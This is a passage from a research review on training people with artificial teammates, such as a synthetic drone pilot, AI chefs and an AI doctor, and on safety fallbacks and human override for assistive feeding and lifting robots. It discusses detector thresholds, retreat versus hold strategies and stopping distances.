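The team score combines alarms, warnings, waypoints visited and good photographs. Teams with the artificial pilot averaged 44 points more than the all-human novice teams, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues report p = .178, and Myers and colleagues, who analysed the four parts of the score together, report p = .286. Teams with the expert pilot did significantly better than both other groups.

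Target processing efficiency measures how quickly a team gets a good photograph once the aircraft has reached the target. Teams with the artificial pilot did significantly worse on this measure than the other two groups. The artificial pilot also flew worse than the novices. In 120 earlier test runs with simple software teammates, it had averaged 889 points, well above the human average, but with people it scored only 608. This drop resembles the gap between self-play and human partners in *Overcooked*, but the cause must be different because this pilot had not learned conventions from its software teammates. It may have misread people's messages or received them at awkward times.

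A team with a weak pilot could still get a respectable overall score because low penalties in one area could offset high penalties in another. Myers and colleagues found that navigators working with the artificial pilot had an average alarm penalty of 1.4 points, compared with 78.1 for those working with a novice. Navigators with the artificial pilot had a higher penalty for missing important waypoints, at 904 against 682, though that difference fell just short of significance (p = .066). The two kinds of team had similar totals but seem to have lost points for different reasons.

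#### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

If the choice of pilot made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 29 per cent of such experiments (p = .286). The result is therefore only weak evidence of a difference. It is also weak evidence against one, because an experiment with ten teams in each condition can miss a fairly large effect.

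The 44-point gap has a standard error of about 32 points, calculated from Cooke and colleagues' figures. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 44 ± 66 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points in favour of the novice teams to 110 points in favour of the teams with the artificial pilot. The upper end is larger than the expert teams' lead over the teams with the artificial pilot.

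To demonstrate equivalence, researchers would have to set the largest tolerable difference in advance and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 20 points and the variation in this experiment, they would need at least 100 teams in each condition. Nobody did this, probably because each session took seven hours.

Cooke and colleagues also excluded the artificial pilot's worst failures from the comparison. In four of the 50 missions, the pilot stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. The researchers treated these scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This makes sense for studying how well people work with a functioning pilot, but the failures are an important result for anyone deciding whether to use the system.

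The expert teams' scores improved over the session, the novice teams' scores stayed about the same, and the scores of the teams with the artificial pilot got worse between the first mission and the fifth. This pattern is suggestive, but a direct test of whether the three trends differed was not significant (p = .166).

#### The same experiment, two conclusions

Myers and colleagues conclude that the artificial pilot maintained "training efficacy". They base this on the team scores and the scores of the human navigators and photographers, which did not differ significantly between teams with the artificial pilot and teams with a novice pilot. Those scores measure performance with the pilot present. The experiment did not test what people had learned or could do without the artificial pilot.

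By 2019, the Arizona State researchers were putting more weight on how the teams interacted, especially their slower target processing and inflexible communication. They concluded that the agent could do its own task but took little account of its teammates' needs. This is compatible with the earlier account, which is more useful to a training manager deciding whether an exercise can go ahead when a team member is missing. The later account matters more to someone worried about what trainees learn from the exercise.

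### How the artificial pilot changed its teammates' habits

Good crews learn to volunteer information before anyone asks. In the main experiment, members of all-human teams asked one another about their status less often as they gained experience. In teams with a novice pilot, these questions fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last. In teams with the artificial pilot, they stayed between five and six in every mission. The teams with the artificial pilot also sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often.

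Cooke and colleagues sum this up by saying that teams with the artificial pilot requested information more often than they volunteered it. Their counts are less clear-cut, because these teams asked fewer questions about status than the others did. The evidence for the summary is that these teams gave few updates, repeated their requests and did not change with practice. The artificial pilot's own messages presumably count towards the team's totals, so a pilot that volunteers little would lower the number of updates even if its human teammates behaved normally.

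The researchers also measured how rigid the communication was. For each minute of a mission, they recorded which of the three crew members sent a message. They then calculated *determinism*, which is higher when the same sequences of messages and silences recur more often. Determinism was 52 per cent in an example team with the artificial pilot, 34 per cent in one with a novice and 47 per cent in one with an expert. Across the experiment, the researchers describe the teams with the artificial pilot as rigid, the novice teams as unstable and the expert teams as in between.

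They suggest that the middle position helped the expert teams cope with surprises such as a new target. That is plausible, but the expert pilots also knew the job far better, which may be enough to explain the higher scores. Readers may also wrongly take "rigid" to mean that a crew followed a strict drill. In the example team, much of the repetition came from periods when all three members were silent.

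The Arizona State researchers call the wider effect entrainment, meaning that one crew member's way of communicating gradually changes everyone else's. Entrainment can also help teams. When the expert pilot asked for information at the right time, the teams' communication and scores improved. Cooke and colleagues propose building an expert artificial teammate that would train people in the same way, without explicit instruction. But the expert stayed with the teams throughout this experiment, and they might have returned to their old habits as soon as nobody was prompting them.

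#### The effect of believing that a teammate is artificial

Some of these changes may come from what people expect of an artificial partner. In an earlier experiment, the researchers gave all 20 teams a human pilot but told half of them that the pilot was synthetic. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, reported early signs that people ignored the supposed machine and sent it terse messages.

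The full results do not support this well. Both groups sent about the same number of messages and had almost identical team scores. People who believed the pilot was synthetic liked it more and were keener to work with it again. They also made more suggestions to their teammates (696 against 511 in total), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a wish to control the automation, but the difference in averages was not significant (p = .45).

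Later analysis found that teams told their human pilot was synthetic took longer over each target, planned ahead less and communicated in more predictable patterns. So believing that a pilot is artificial may be enough to make a crew more rigid. The deception was not very convincing, though. When asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90 per cent of the people in the "synthetic" group said yes, although the question probably prompted some of them.

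Believing that a teammate is an AI may hurt performance more when the task is harder. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled a supposed AI teammate. Teams that thought they had an AI member did worse than teams that knew they were all human, and the gap was largest on difficult tasks. The study attributes part of this to the AI's limited ability to respond to subtle human cues. But a person controlled the supposed AI, so the difference must come from what the others believed or how the expert was allowed to behave.

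### What happened when the pilot made mistakes

In a third experiment, the Arizona State researchers tested how crews cope when things go wrong. A trained researcher in another room played the pilot, imitating the artificial pilot's style of communication. The crews flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart. From the second mission onwards, the researchers introduced two kinds of fault:

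- **Automation failures** affected the displays, for example by showing the wrong distance to the target.
- **Autonomy failures** affected the behaviour of the supposed artificial pilot.

In the final mission, they also staged a cyber-attack, which the crews handled poorly.

The crews improved by the usual measures. Their scores rose, they processed targets faster, and they volunteered more information and requested less. As the missions went on, they also overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures, so a crew can become better at working with an artificial teammate while becoming worse at dealing with its mistakes.

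One explanation is that people came to rely on the pilot and stopped checking it. *This ASU professor worked with AI before it was cool* (ASU News, 2026), a profile of Nancy Cooke, who led the Arizona State research, reports her team's general finding that people often trust AI teammates too much and change their own behaviour to fit the AI's, even when it is performing badly. In the final mission, one low-scoring crew overcame a display fault, but its navigator sent no messages while the pilot was malfunctioning.

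The decline has other possible explanations. The experiment had no comparison group of crews who believed their pilot was human, so people might miss a colleague's mistakes just as often. Later failures may also have been harder to spot, or the crews may have been tired. Because a person was playing the pilot, researchers chose the faults. A learned agent's faults might be stranger, or much easier to notice.

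Crews that changed their communication more flexibly during a failure tended to do better. In *Effective Team Interaction for Adaptive Training and Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019) therefore recommend practice in coordination as well as in each person's own role.

### Do trainees carry these habits to human colleagues?

In *Overcooked*, people learned to keep clear of the self-play agents' fixed route, and a drone crew could pick up similar habits. Suppose a trainee photographer finds that the artificial pilot ignores early warnings about the next picture and responds only to a direct request in a set form. The trainee would stop giving the warnings because they have no effect. A human pilot on a later crew may rely on those warnings and take silence to mean that everything is fine, a problem that a good simulator score would not reveal.

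The Synthetic Teammate experiments did not test for this, because each crew kept the same pilot throughout. Testing for transfer requires at least two stages, in which people first practise with either an artificial or a human partner and then all work with humans they have not met.

#### A direct test in a cooking game

Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024) tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, in *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*. They adapted the video game *Overcooked* so that one player is a waiter, who knows what the customers like and recommends which dishes to serve, and the other is a chef, who knows which ingredients are left and cooks. Neither sees the other's information, so a good waiter has to learn how chefs think.

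The study had 52 volunteers. Fourteen of them first became experienced chefs by playing ten games each, and the researchers used a clustering program to sort their play into three styles. New waiters then trained for 75 minutes with one of three partners:

- an experienced human chef;
- an "apprentice" agent, which had learned from the recorded games to choose dishes as the human chefs did;
- a hand-programmed agent that followed the waiter's recommendations whenever it could.

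A fourth group had no practice. Nobody was told whether the chef they trained with was human. Afterwards, every waiter played three games with a human chef whose style matched their training and three with a human chef whose style did not.

During training, waiters earned the most with human chefs, somewhat less with the hand-programmed agent and far less with the apprentice. In the test games with human chefs, earnings did not differ significantly among the four groups, one of which had no practice.

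Training for 75 minutes with a poor artificial partner did no measurable harm, but practice with a *human* chef had no measurable benefit either. If the test could not detect the benefit of ordinary training, it would probably also have missed the harm done by a bad habit. Chang and colleagues accept that their study cannot show whether artificial partners train people as well as human ones do.

They suggest several reasons. The scenarios were random, so luck may have affected the results more than skill did. Waiters could watch replays of the chef's work during training but not in the test. The groups were also small, and the reported statistics imply that the final comparison included only 33 waiters. The study measured only the tips that each pair earned together, so the score could have looked normal even if a waiter had picked up an odd habit that the chef worked around.

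The waiters' opinions of their training partners are more informative. They rated human chefs higher than either agent on nearly every measure. They rated the two agents about equally, even though one earned much more than the other, which suggests that people don't necessarily see a more competent agent as a better partner.

#### Nurses who trained with an artificial doctor

The clinical evidence is a little stronger. Liaw and colleagues had 64 nursing students in Singapore practise treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in virtual reality. Half, chosen at random, trained alone with an AI doctor, a voice chatbot that the researchers had developed from recorded conversations between nursing and medical students. The other half trained in groups with real medical students, who controlled the doctor's avatar. In a two-hour session, the nursing students worked through two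 scenarios in which they assessed a patient and reported their findings to the doctor.

Within two weeks, each student had to look after a deteriorating manikin and communicate with a doctor about it. Two assessors, who did not know how the students had trained, scored videos of the test. The students who had trained with the AI averaged 29.3 for communication, and the others 27.1 (P = .21). The two groups' scores for sepsis care were also similar.

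These figures are more informative than the drone experiment's comparison of team scores. They imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.3 points worse to 5.9 points better for the AI group, so a large deficit in communication is unlikely, at least on this scale. Liaw and colleagues reasonably conclude that the AI doctor was "not inferior", although they had not set a non-inferiority margin beforehand.

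The scale was a nine-item checklist of recommended practices, such as stating a concern clearly and repeating back an instruction. The AI doctor and the medical students were both there to practise these routines, so it is not surprising that the routines carried over. A checklist is less likely to detect the subtler habits seen in the drone experiments, such as waiting to be asked.

Students who had trained with the AI were less confident afterwards about communicating with other professions, rating themselves 60.1 out of 100 on average, compared with 69.6 in the other group (P = .008). Much of this gap existed before the training, when the averages were 53.3 and 59.9. Feedback also differed, as students in the AI group reviewed their own performance with a checklist, while the others had a discussion led by a facilitator. These differences make it hard to say how much the artificial doctor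 contributed to any of the results.

### Learned and language-model teammates in simulators

The artificial drone pilot took more than a decade to develop and cost millions of dollars. Myers and colleagues estimated that it would take more than another decade to pay for itself, even if replacing one crew member in three cut training costs by a third. Machine learning could make artificial teammates much cheaper, but a learned teammate may bring its own arbitrary conventions into the training.

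In work funded by the US Army, Ustun, Kumar and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train characters for military simulations. In *Adaptive Synthetic Characters for Military Training*, they argue that rule-based characters are brittle because engineers cannot write a rule for every situation. In one demonstration, an agent learned in 15 minutes to take cover from an enemy. In another, a team trained with reinforcement learning defended a room against scripted attackers who entered one at a time and went to set positions.

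These were proofs of concept with simulated soldiers, and the learned characters were opponents of the scripted team. Because such a character had practised against only one script, it might perform badly or behave oddly when a human trainee came through the door in a way the script did not.

More recent projects mostly use language models in roles other than teammate. In Hans, Ustun and colleagues' *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025), language models draft the orders and unit movements for an Army exercise, and human experts check the parts that need judgment. In Chan, Hung and colleagues' *Large Language Model–Powered AI-Assisted Simulated Patient for Nursing Education* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o plays a patient whom students question in a triage game. The systematic review *AI-Powered Simulation for Nursing Education* includes several studies of virtual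 patients.

A patient is an easier role for an AI to play than a colleague, because students have to diagnose the patient but do not depend on it to carry out half of the treatment. Even so, Chan and colleagues list invented facts and inconsistent role-play as persistent problems with virtual patients. In a teammate, inconsistency might be worse than a fixed quirk, since trainees could not tell whether a misunderstanding was their own fault. The evidence on what students learn from such systems is limited. *Artificial intelligence and virtual reality-based communication skills training in nursing education*, another systematic review, reports gains in students' confidence about end-of-life conversations but rates the certainty of that evidence as low.

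*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) is closer to the drone experiments. Participants learned about an artificial teammate in one of three ways, then flew four simulated reconnaissance rounds with it. The study is about how to introduce people to an agent they will keep working with, rather than how to prepare them for a human crew.

The most useful direct evidence on learned or language-model teammates appears to be missing. No study published in 2025 or 2026 has come to light in which military, aviation or clinical trainees practised beside such a teammate and then worked with unfamiliar human colleagues. Armed forces and airlines may have run unpublished tests. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) note a similar gap in the wider field in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, citing an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents, mostly in laboratories.

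## What should the agent do when it cannot read its partner?

When an agent cannot read its partner, it should usually back away gently, because continuing could cause harm and freezing often doesn't help. The main exception is when the person is relying on the robot, for instance to stay upright. To fall back safely, the agent has to detect that something about the partner is unfamiliar, decide when to stop using its learned policy, and choose a safer action, none of which PALM, the itch-scratching system, could do.

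### Noticing that a partner is unfamiliar

A robot that predicts a person's next action can check the prediction a moment later. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, applied this idea to a small drone flying around a person. The drone predicts movement by assuming that people move in ways that make sense given their goals. If someone's movements don't fit this model, the drone treats this as evidence that the model is wrong. Its predictions quickly become less certain, so it has to allow for more places where the person might go. The method needs no recordings of strange behaviour, which is a large advantage. But a feeding robot can't handle uncertainty by giving people more room, as a drone can, because it has to come close to feed them.

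Disagreement among models is another signal. Models trained on the same data tend to agree about familiar situations and diverge in unfamiliar ones. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, measure the uncertainty of a proposed action as

*u* = Var(*p*) + α*d*².

Here Var(*p*) is the variance among the models' estimates of the risk, *d* is the distance between a predicted outcome and the average prediction, and α is the weight given to that distance. The robot is less likely to choose an action with a high *u*. Zhong and colleagues propose testing whether *u* rises with the actual prediction error, but their published results do not include that test. Models trained on the same narrow set of partners may also agree on a wrong estimate.

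Unusual forces and sounds can reveal trouble during contact. *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* (Park, Hoshi and Kemp, 2017) describes a system that monitors 17 signals from a feeding robot, including the force on the spoon, the torque in the arm's joints, sound, and the positions of the spoon and mouth. A network trained on successful feedings compresses and reconstructs these signals. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, so the system scores how poor each reconstruction is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some stages of a normal feeding are also hard to reconstruct, so the threshold is the score expected at that stage plus a constant *c*, which sets the sensitivity.

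The main test used 352 feedings with eight able-bodied people, 160 of them with staged problems such as a knocked spoon, a covered face or a frozen robot. The researchers trained the detector on seven people and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each person had been tested. The area under the curve was 0.871, which means that the detector would score a randomly chosen problem feeding above a randomly chosen normal one about 87 per cent of the time. At a threshold that causes false alarms in 1 per cent of normal feedings, it could catch at most 88 per cent of problems, because the area must be at least 0.99 times the share caught.

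Although each test involved a new person, the detector was meant to detect unusual events more than unusual people. The researchers had told everyone to keep their upper body still, so the detector, like the worn sensors in WAFFLE, could wrongly treat a constant tremor as a reason to stop.

Contact can also come too late to serve as a warning, as when a fork approaches an eye. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, simulated a robot arm that could short-circuit a battery by bringing a metal object close to both terminals. In one set of tests, two thirds of the dangerous events involved no contact. A monitor that relied on contact intervened in 9.7 per cent of the robot's actions without reducing the danger.

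A clash of conventions may not trigger any of these signals. For example, the diners who stopped the spoon by opening their mouths were making an ordinary movement.

### Deciding when to stop trusting the policy

A monitor with a low error rate can still interrupt often. Suppose it checks the diner once a second during a 20-minute meal, which makes 1,200 checks. If 1 per cent of the checks produce a false alarm, the robot will stop needlessly about 12 times, compared with about once at 0.1 per cent.

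Real meals with a robot can take much longer. In the study by Nanavati and colleagues, five of the six meals in a cafeteria, office or conference room lasted between 51 and 57 minutes. At one check a second, a 57-minute meal would involve about 3,400 checks, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would cause 34 false alarms. Park's detector checks 20 times a second, or 1,200 times a minute. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the developer says whether it is per check or per bite. If 1 per cent of bites caused a false alarm, even the person who ate 31 bites would have only one needless stop in about three meals.

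This calculation gives the number of alarms, but the number of separate stops could be lower because alarms tend to cluster. A cough that lasts three seconds might trigger three alarms in a row. Waiting for two consecutive alarms would filter out brief glitches but delay the response to a real problem by a second.

Needless stops matter more when real danger is rare. If a dangerous misunderstanding happens once in 100 meals, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces about 1,200 false alarms for each real emergency. Users and caregivers could easily learn to ignore the alarms.

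A simple rule for setting the threshold is to stop when *pH* > *S*, where *p* is the probability that carrying on will hurt the person, *H* is how bad the injury would be, and *S* is how bad stopping would be. If stopping only delays a bite of food, *S* is small and even a slight risk of injury justifies stopping. If stopping could make someone fall, *S* may be larger than *pH*.

The rule works only if *p* is *calibrated*, meaning that when the predicted chance of a collision is 70 per cent, a collision follows about 70 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that a model can rank risks well without being calibrated. When they added a training penalty for poor calibration, the average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 0.14 to 0.04, but the model's ability to rank risky actions above safe ones barely changed.

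Even then, a threshold the researchers set to catch 90 per cent of collisions in one part of their simulated data missed 14 per cent in another part, instead of the intended 10. They warn that a new building or different lighting can undo the calibration. A new user presumably can too, which is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar users.

### A ladder of fallbacks

In the system that Zhong and colleagues proposed in August 2026, a learned model ranks up to 16 possible actions by expected progress and risk. A separate program with no learned parts then rejects any action that breaks fixed limits on matters such as speed, joint angles and stopping distance. The learned model cannot overrule it. If no action survives, the robot moves through four steps:

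1. **Stop** with a braking movement that engineers have checked in advance.
2. **Back out** by reversing its recent movements to the last position from which it had an acceptable action.
3. **Replan** with more candidate actions and a shorter planning horizon.
4. **Call a human** to operate the robot remotely, and save a recording for later training.

The robot is supposed to go down the list until a step succeeds. The system assumes that the robot can always stop safely, so the later steps are presumably meant to help it resume the task.

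Zhong and colleagues insist that developers report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside how often it collides, because a robot can avoid collisions by hardly moving. In their simulated tests, with 600 trials for each version, adding the fixed safety check to the basic robot cut collisions from 18 to 4 per cent, but the robot got stuck in 17 per cent of trials instead of 12, and success stayed about the same. The complete system collided in 3 per cent of trials, succeeded in 62 per cent and had a fallback rate of 8 per cent. They also call for a separate rate for each of the four steps, but their results table gives only the total. The breakdown matters because a brief pause and a call for human help have very different consequences.

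The safety check does not protect a person who moves into the robot's path after the check ends. None of the tests included a person. The ladder's fixed order also suits a robot moving through a room better than one holding a patient.

Other systems choose a fallback to suit the situation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes one that hands control to a simpler safety controller if it predicts danger a short time ahead. Another uses a large language model to select a fallback, and a third generates new fallbacks while the robot is running. The third treats a fallback as safe if it stays away from known failures, which gives little assurance of safety with a person whose reactions nobody has recorded.

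Sometimes the agent's best response is to ask the person. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this in a puzzle task where a person can see the finished pattern and an AI can see the available pieces. If the AI is unsure which piece the person means, it can ask instead of declining to choose. The study also examines whether the person recognises the AI's uncertainty and can supply the missing information. A feeding robot could also ask "Are you ready?", but a diner who relies on voice control cannot easily answer while chewing.

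### Holding still compared with backing away

The September 2026 study by Cao and colleagues compared four fallbacks directly. In a simulated battery-recycling cell, a robot arm carried an object past a charged battery with two exposed terminals. The arm's policy was fixed, and a filter predicted where each command would take the object over the next three time steps. If the object would come too close to the terminals, the filter replaced the command in one of four ways:

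- **Holding** cancels the movement and leaves the arm where it is.
- **Retreating** moves the object away from the danger.
- **Projecting** calculates the smallest change that makes the command acceptable.
- **Searching** tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original command, and takes the first acceptable one.

The table shows results for a filter that rejected any command predicted to bring the object within 20 millimetres of both terminals. Each row comes from 192 trials with matched starting conditions. A trial counted as hazardous if the object actually came that close to both terminals.

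| Fallback | Task completed | Hazardous trials | Commands rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreating | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Projecting | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Searching | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

The arm completed 28 percentage points fewer tasks when it held its position than when it retreated, and holding did not measurably reduce the hazard. With two other filter rules, the loss was about 30 points. This is probably because the policy's input barely changes while the arm stays still, so the policy keeps issuing the same unacceptable command. The filter also rejected a much higher share of commands when the arm held its position, which fits this explanation. The feeding robot that paused in front of an open mouth got stuck in a similar way.

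Projecting and searching left more hazard because they changed the command as little as possible, which kept the object near the edge of the danger zone. When the projection method could use up more of its remaining safety margin, the share of hazardous trials rose from 10.9 to 17.7 per cent under one of the other rules.

Retreating also did better than holding when the battery's position varied from trial to trial, with 70.3 per cent of tasks completed compared with 54.2 per cent. With a second policy and a different task, however, holding and retreating both succeeded in 56.2 per cent of trials under the rule the researchers used to compare them. Retreating still had fewer hazardous trials, at 6.2 per cent compared with 9.4 per cent. Only the difference in hazard carried over, although Cao and colleagues conclude that the ordering did.

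No human partner took part, and several features of the task may not carry over to one. Unlike a battery, a person may follow a retreating spoon, grab the robot's arm or flinch. Keeping the object away from the battery's terminals removes the danger, but a care robot has to touch people to do its job. Backing away may also be unsafe with a person, who could fall if the robot was supporting them.

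The filter was also given the exact shape and position of everything in the simulation. Adding errors of around 10 millimetres to the estimated size of the carried object raised the share of hazardous trials from 1.6 to 12.0 per cent under one rule. Errors twice as large in the terminals' positions raised it only to 9.4 per cent, because they did not shift every distance in the same direction. A robot that underestimates the size of someone's arm could make the more damaging kind of error, since it would overestimate its clearance on every side.

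### A spoon that breaks before it does harm

Some safeguards require no model of the person. In *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding*, Chang, Yow and colleagues (2025) designed a 3D-printed spoon holder with a weak point that snaps in a collision. They aimed for a breaking force of 65 newtons, roughly the weight of 6.6 kilograms, because this is the most force the ISO 15066 standard allows a collaborative robot to exert on a person's face. To ensure the holder would withstand normal use, they measured the forces involved in scooping uncooked black beans, applied a safety factor of 2.5, and set a minimum strength of 25 newtons.

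The holder is U-shaped, with a slot cut across its base. Its printed layers run parallel to the intended break, so it snaps cleanly. In drop tests, a holder with a slot one millimetre deep and three layers of outer wall broke at 65.0 newtons. A two-millimetre slot lowered the breaking force to 45.0 newtons, so engineers could make a weaker holder for someone with a lower pain threshold.

The figure of 65.0 is imprecise because two of three holders broke at the drop height used to calculate it, and the researchers could measure the peak force only for the one that survived. They say the true breaking force is slightly higher than the recorded one, which would put it just above the limit. They also tested only straight, sudden impacts on a test rig, not a robot arm, angled blows or slow pressing.

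A breakaway holder works the same way whether the collision comes from a spasm, a software fault or a clash of conventions. But it acts only after contact, and a fork could injure an eye with far less than 65 newtons, so it is best as a last resort behind more sensitive safeguards. The robot used by Nanavati and colleagues stops if it measures more than 1 newton while approaching the face. It also stops if it receives no "all clear" from its central safety program for half a second, so it does not have to recognise what has gone wrong.

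### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm that holds a spoon rigidly in a diner's mouth is a hazard if the diner coughs or jerks their head. The robot described in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* places the tip of the spoon about four centimetres inside the mouth. When its monitor detects a problem, the robot pauses, then moves the arm back to where the movement began, keeping the spoon level.

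The spoon's path out of the mouth matters too. In *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head*, San, Ravichandram and colleagues (2025) found that moving the spoon straight in and straight out minimised the force in a simulation with a still head. A person in difficulty is unlikely to keep still and may bite down. Letting the arm give way when pushed can help in the meantime. During contact, the robots in *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) switch to a compliant mode that adjusts to measured forces, and they make an emergency stop above a set limit. No study described here has compared stopping rigidly, stopping softly and withdrawing while the spoon is in a real person's mouth.

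Withdrawing the spoon does not help someone who is already choking. For users who cannot deal with choking themselves, *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding* suggests an alarm to alert caregivers. The man who used the paper's robot at home could not speak and had difficulty swallowing, so the researchers sat him upright and served him yogurt.

A person half lifted from a chair may fall if the robot stops helping, since someone as weak as the simulated person in Ban's study cannot finish standing alone. "Stopping" could mean keeping the motors on to support the person's weight, or it could mean cutting the power. The feeding robot's arms have springs that keep them from dropping quickly without power, but those springs are meant to support the arms, not a patient. Slowly lowering the person back to the seat seems the better fallback, provided the seat is still under them.

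A lifting robot could plan for this before it begins. Zhong's safety check rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to brake safely. A lifting robot could similarly reject any movement after which it could neither finish standing the person up nor lower them safely. This would require a reliable estimate of the person's strength and balance, which is hardest to get for an unfamiliar user.

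When a simulated crew loses its pilot, as happened in a few of the drone missions, no one is in physical danger, but the exercise can fail because the aircraft keeps flying. A useful fallback would be for the pilot agent to hold a steady course, tell the crew that it needs help, and alert the instructor. If it went silent instead, trainees might blame their own messages or learn to expect silence from colleagues.

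### How cautious should the fallback be?

The case for a cautious fallback is that a missed warning could injure someone who cannot push the arm away, whereas a needless pause only delays a mouthful of food. Detectors are least reliable with unusual users, so developers have reason to leave a wide safety margin. In the battery study, agents that retreated completed almost as many tasks as agents with no filter, which suggests that a well-chosen fallback can add caution with little loss in task completion.

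However, people may not use an aid that keeps stopping. The robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding* takes about 40 seconds to complete a cycle of scooping and feeding. If 12 needless stops each meant repeating that cycle, a 20-minute meal would take eight minutes longer. The man who used Nanavati's robot at home said he would have been frustrated if it had kept repeating a failed action without letting him take control. He also expected that if setting up and adjusting the robot took too long, his caregivers would lose patience and feed him themselves, which would be safe but would defeat the purpose of the robot.

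Developers can require different levels of evidence for different responses. A brief pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a weak signal can justify it, while calling a caregiver should require stronger evidence. Sensitivity can also depend on where the robot is. Nanavati's robot tolerates 4 newtons of force during most movements but only 1 newton as it approaches the face.

Researchers have sometimes made safety checks less sensitive to keep a trial running. When eight people with motor impairments tested the robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding*, the developers reduced the sensitivity of its anomaly detector to avoid false alarms. They also turned off the arm's automatic response to touch, because its sensors might have reported false contact. The robot then succeeded in delivering food in 99 of 100 attempts. These choices were reasonable in a laboratory where an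 experimenter was always ready to press a stop button, but someone eating alone would not have that protection.

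## Can the person take over in time?

A person can often take over in time while the robot is moving slowly or is some distance away, but usually not in the last few centimetres before contact. *Human override* means any way for a person to stop, correct or replace the agent's action. How well it protects someone depends mostly on the robot's speed and which controls that person can operate.

### Who holds the controls

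| Form of override | Who usually holds it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | User, caregiver or researcher | Somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button |
| Control that moves the robot only while held | User | It is tiring, and a spasm could keep it pressed |
| Assertiveness setting | User, before or between actions | It is too slow for an emergency |
| Shared steering | User, together with the robot | The user may not know whose command the robot is following |
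| Caregiver's takeover | Caregiver | The caregiver has to stay close and pay attention |
| Instructor's intervention | Instructor in a simulator | Trainees may not learn to handle the fault themselves |

*NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely operated robot with two kinds of stop button. One makes the arms hold their position but lets a helper move them by hand, while the other cuts the power. If an arm were pressing on somebody, the first kind would probably be more useful, because a helper could move the arm away.

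A control that works only while held stops the robot when the user lets go, whereas a robot with a stop button carries on unless the user presses it. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023), people with motor impairments mostly preferred the control they had to hold, both for driving a robot and for moving its arm.

A user can also feel in control without being able to stop the robot. *Control Without Control* (2026) suggests that robots can create this feeling by responding to people's natural signals, even without giving them explicit control. The two home users of the WAFFLE feeding system gave it the highest mark for feeling in control when they ate alone, and one told Padmanabha and colleagues, "I'm in control of the meal". Yet the robot ignored their wearable sensors in the last 5 centimetres.

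### How far a spoon travels before it stops

Suppose a spoon moves towards a diner's mouth at 10 centimetres a second. The diner needs 1 second to notice a problem and act, and the robot needs another 0.2 seconds to stop. If the spoon keeps its speed until then, it travels

10 × (1 + 0.2) = 12 centimetres.

A diner who notices a problem when the spoon is 5 centimetres away therefore cannot stop it before it arrives. For the diner to stop it in time, the spoon would have to move at no more than about 4 centimetres a second (5 centimetres ÷ 1.2 seconds). Slowing to this speed for the last 5 centimetres adds about 0.7 seconds to each bite, which seems an acceptable delay.

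But slowing down doesn't protect the whole approach. If the problem starts when the spoon is 2 centimetres away, the spoon would have to be moving slower than 1.7 centimetres a second for a person to stop it in time. At some point the robot has to stop automatically, because no person can react quickly enough.

Some robots also respond much more slowly than the one in this example. The arm in *Development of a Feeding Assistive Robot* (2023) took an average of 1.03 seconds to respond to commands. If it took that long to respond to a stop command, a spoon moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel about 20 centimetres before stopping, and the safe speed for the last 5 centimetres would fall to about 2.5 centimetres a second.

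### When the user cannot press the button

The impairment that makes someone need a feeding robot may also prevent them from pressing its stop button. One of the WAFFLE home users controls a computer by moving his head while a camera tracks a reflective dot on his nose. If his only stop control were a button on the screen, he would have to steer the cursor to it with his head while a fork approached his face, and a cough could move the cursor away.

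The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes the controls available to people with motor impairments as slow, noisy and tiring. Fully manual control is therefore often impractical, but full autonomy can leave people vulnerable if the robot misinterprets what they want. Tests with able-bodied volunteers do not reveal this problem. In *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022), both the diner and a researcher could press an emergency stop, but all 11 diners were able-bodied.

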